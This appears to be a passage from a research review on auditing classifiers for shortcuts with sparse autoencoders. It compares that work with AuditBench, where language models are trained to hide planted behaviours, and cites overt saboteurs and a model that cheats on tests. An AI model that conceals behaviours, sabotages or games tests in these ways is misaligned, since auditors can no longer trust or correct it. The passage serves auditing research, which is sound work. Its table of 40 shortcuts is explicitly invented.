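In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for several shortcuts in one image data set by finding which parts of each image the classifier relies on. They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to three models: the classifier under audit, a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender, and a reference classifier trained on data balanced for that attribute. They then remove from the other two rankings whatever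 the reference classifier's ranking can predict. If the remainders agree, the audited classifier relies on areas where the attribute is visible, beyond what the task requires.

Earlier work averaged these maps over the whole data set, which hides a shortcut that appears in only some of the images. Achara and colleagues instead group images with similar maps. On five data sets, including Waterbirds and ISIC, the groups had different patterns and error rates, so an auditor can start with the groups where the classifier fails most often. But someone has to supply the attribute and its labels. The method shows how many ways a classifier uses a shortcut that someone already suspects, but it doesn't find new ones.

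### How far hidden behaviours resemble shortcuts

SAEs performed poorly in *AuditBench*, but this is weak evidence against using them on classifiers. The tools that beat them rely on getting a language model to write freely, which a classifier that returns only a label or a score can't do. In a shortcut audit, the alternatives to SAEs would be the simpler methods already mentioned, such as counting words, listing the tokens a probe responds to and looking through misclassified images.

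SAEs are also easier to use on a classifier, because an auditor can rank latents by their effect on one logit, as SHIFT does, using the classifier's own data. The *AuditBench* agent had a list of latents that activated strongly on general prompts, with no measure of their effect on the hidden behaviour. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces that may make their planted behaviours easier to find than faults that develop more gradually. Classifier shortcuts usually come from training on ordinary data, so they may lack these traces.

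Deliberate concealment matters less for classifiers. Nobody trains a pneumonia classifier to hide its use of a metal token, so in this respect it resembles the overt saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues caught. A shortcut is hard to notice because it agrees with the correct answer in the data. An auditor can judge a language model's reply about AI regulation in isolation, but can't recognise a shortcut from a classifier's correct answers.

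The tool-to-agent gap probably carries over to classifier audits. An auditor who sees a latent labelled "competitive programming problem format" has to infer that the model cheats on tests, much as one who sees "full stops" has to infer that the AI-written texts in a data set end differently. Kantamneni and colleagues made the second inference by going back to the data, which an auditor with hundreds of latents to review might not do.

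### What a test of recall would have to include

No published test has yet measured what share of the hidden shortcuts an SAE audit finds when each classifier has several, the auditor is blinded and there are clean controls. The test of DIAL+ comes closest because DIAL+ received no description of the cue, but it counted correct answers and had only one known shortcut per data set.

The experimenters should count only the planted cues that a classifier uses, which would exclude the clock in the dog recordings. They would need to plant rare and faint cues, and more than one cue in some of the classifiers, since an auditor who finds one may stop looking. Whoever picks the layer, the dictionary and the number of latents to read would also have to be blind to the planted cues.

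A classifier trained on data balanced for the planted cue may still use other shortcuts. If an auditor reports one, such as the crowd noise, the experimenters would have to test it before calling it a false alarm. Wrong guesses should also lower an auditor's score. *AuditBench* is generous in allowing ten guesses per run when only one has to be right.

Some auditors should work without a dictionary, given the same time and classifiers as those who have one. The two groups would have to be different people, because nobody can audit the same classifier blind twice. AI agents avoid this problem, but Anthropic found that they sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so the share of faults they find may not match a human auditor's.

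The experimenters should also record where each miss happened. In this invented example, the classifiers use 40 planted shortcuts.

| Step | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| The classifier uses the cue | 40 |
| The dictionary has a latent that follows it | 32 |
| The latent ranks high enough for the auditor to read it | 28 |
| The auditor names the cue correctly | 21 |
| The auditor judges it to be a shortcut | 18 |

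Recall is 18 out of 40, or 45% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 60%). A dictionary with a latent for every cue would prevent only the misses caused by cues that had no latent. If the later steps succeeded at the same rates as before, recall would rise to 56%, and most of the remaining misses would be shortcuts that the auditor had read about and misnamed, or had seen and accepted.
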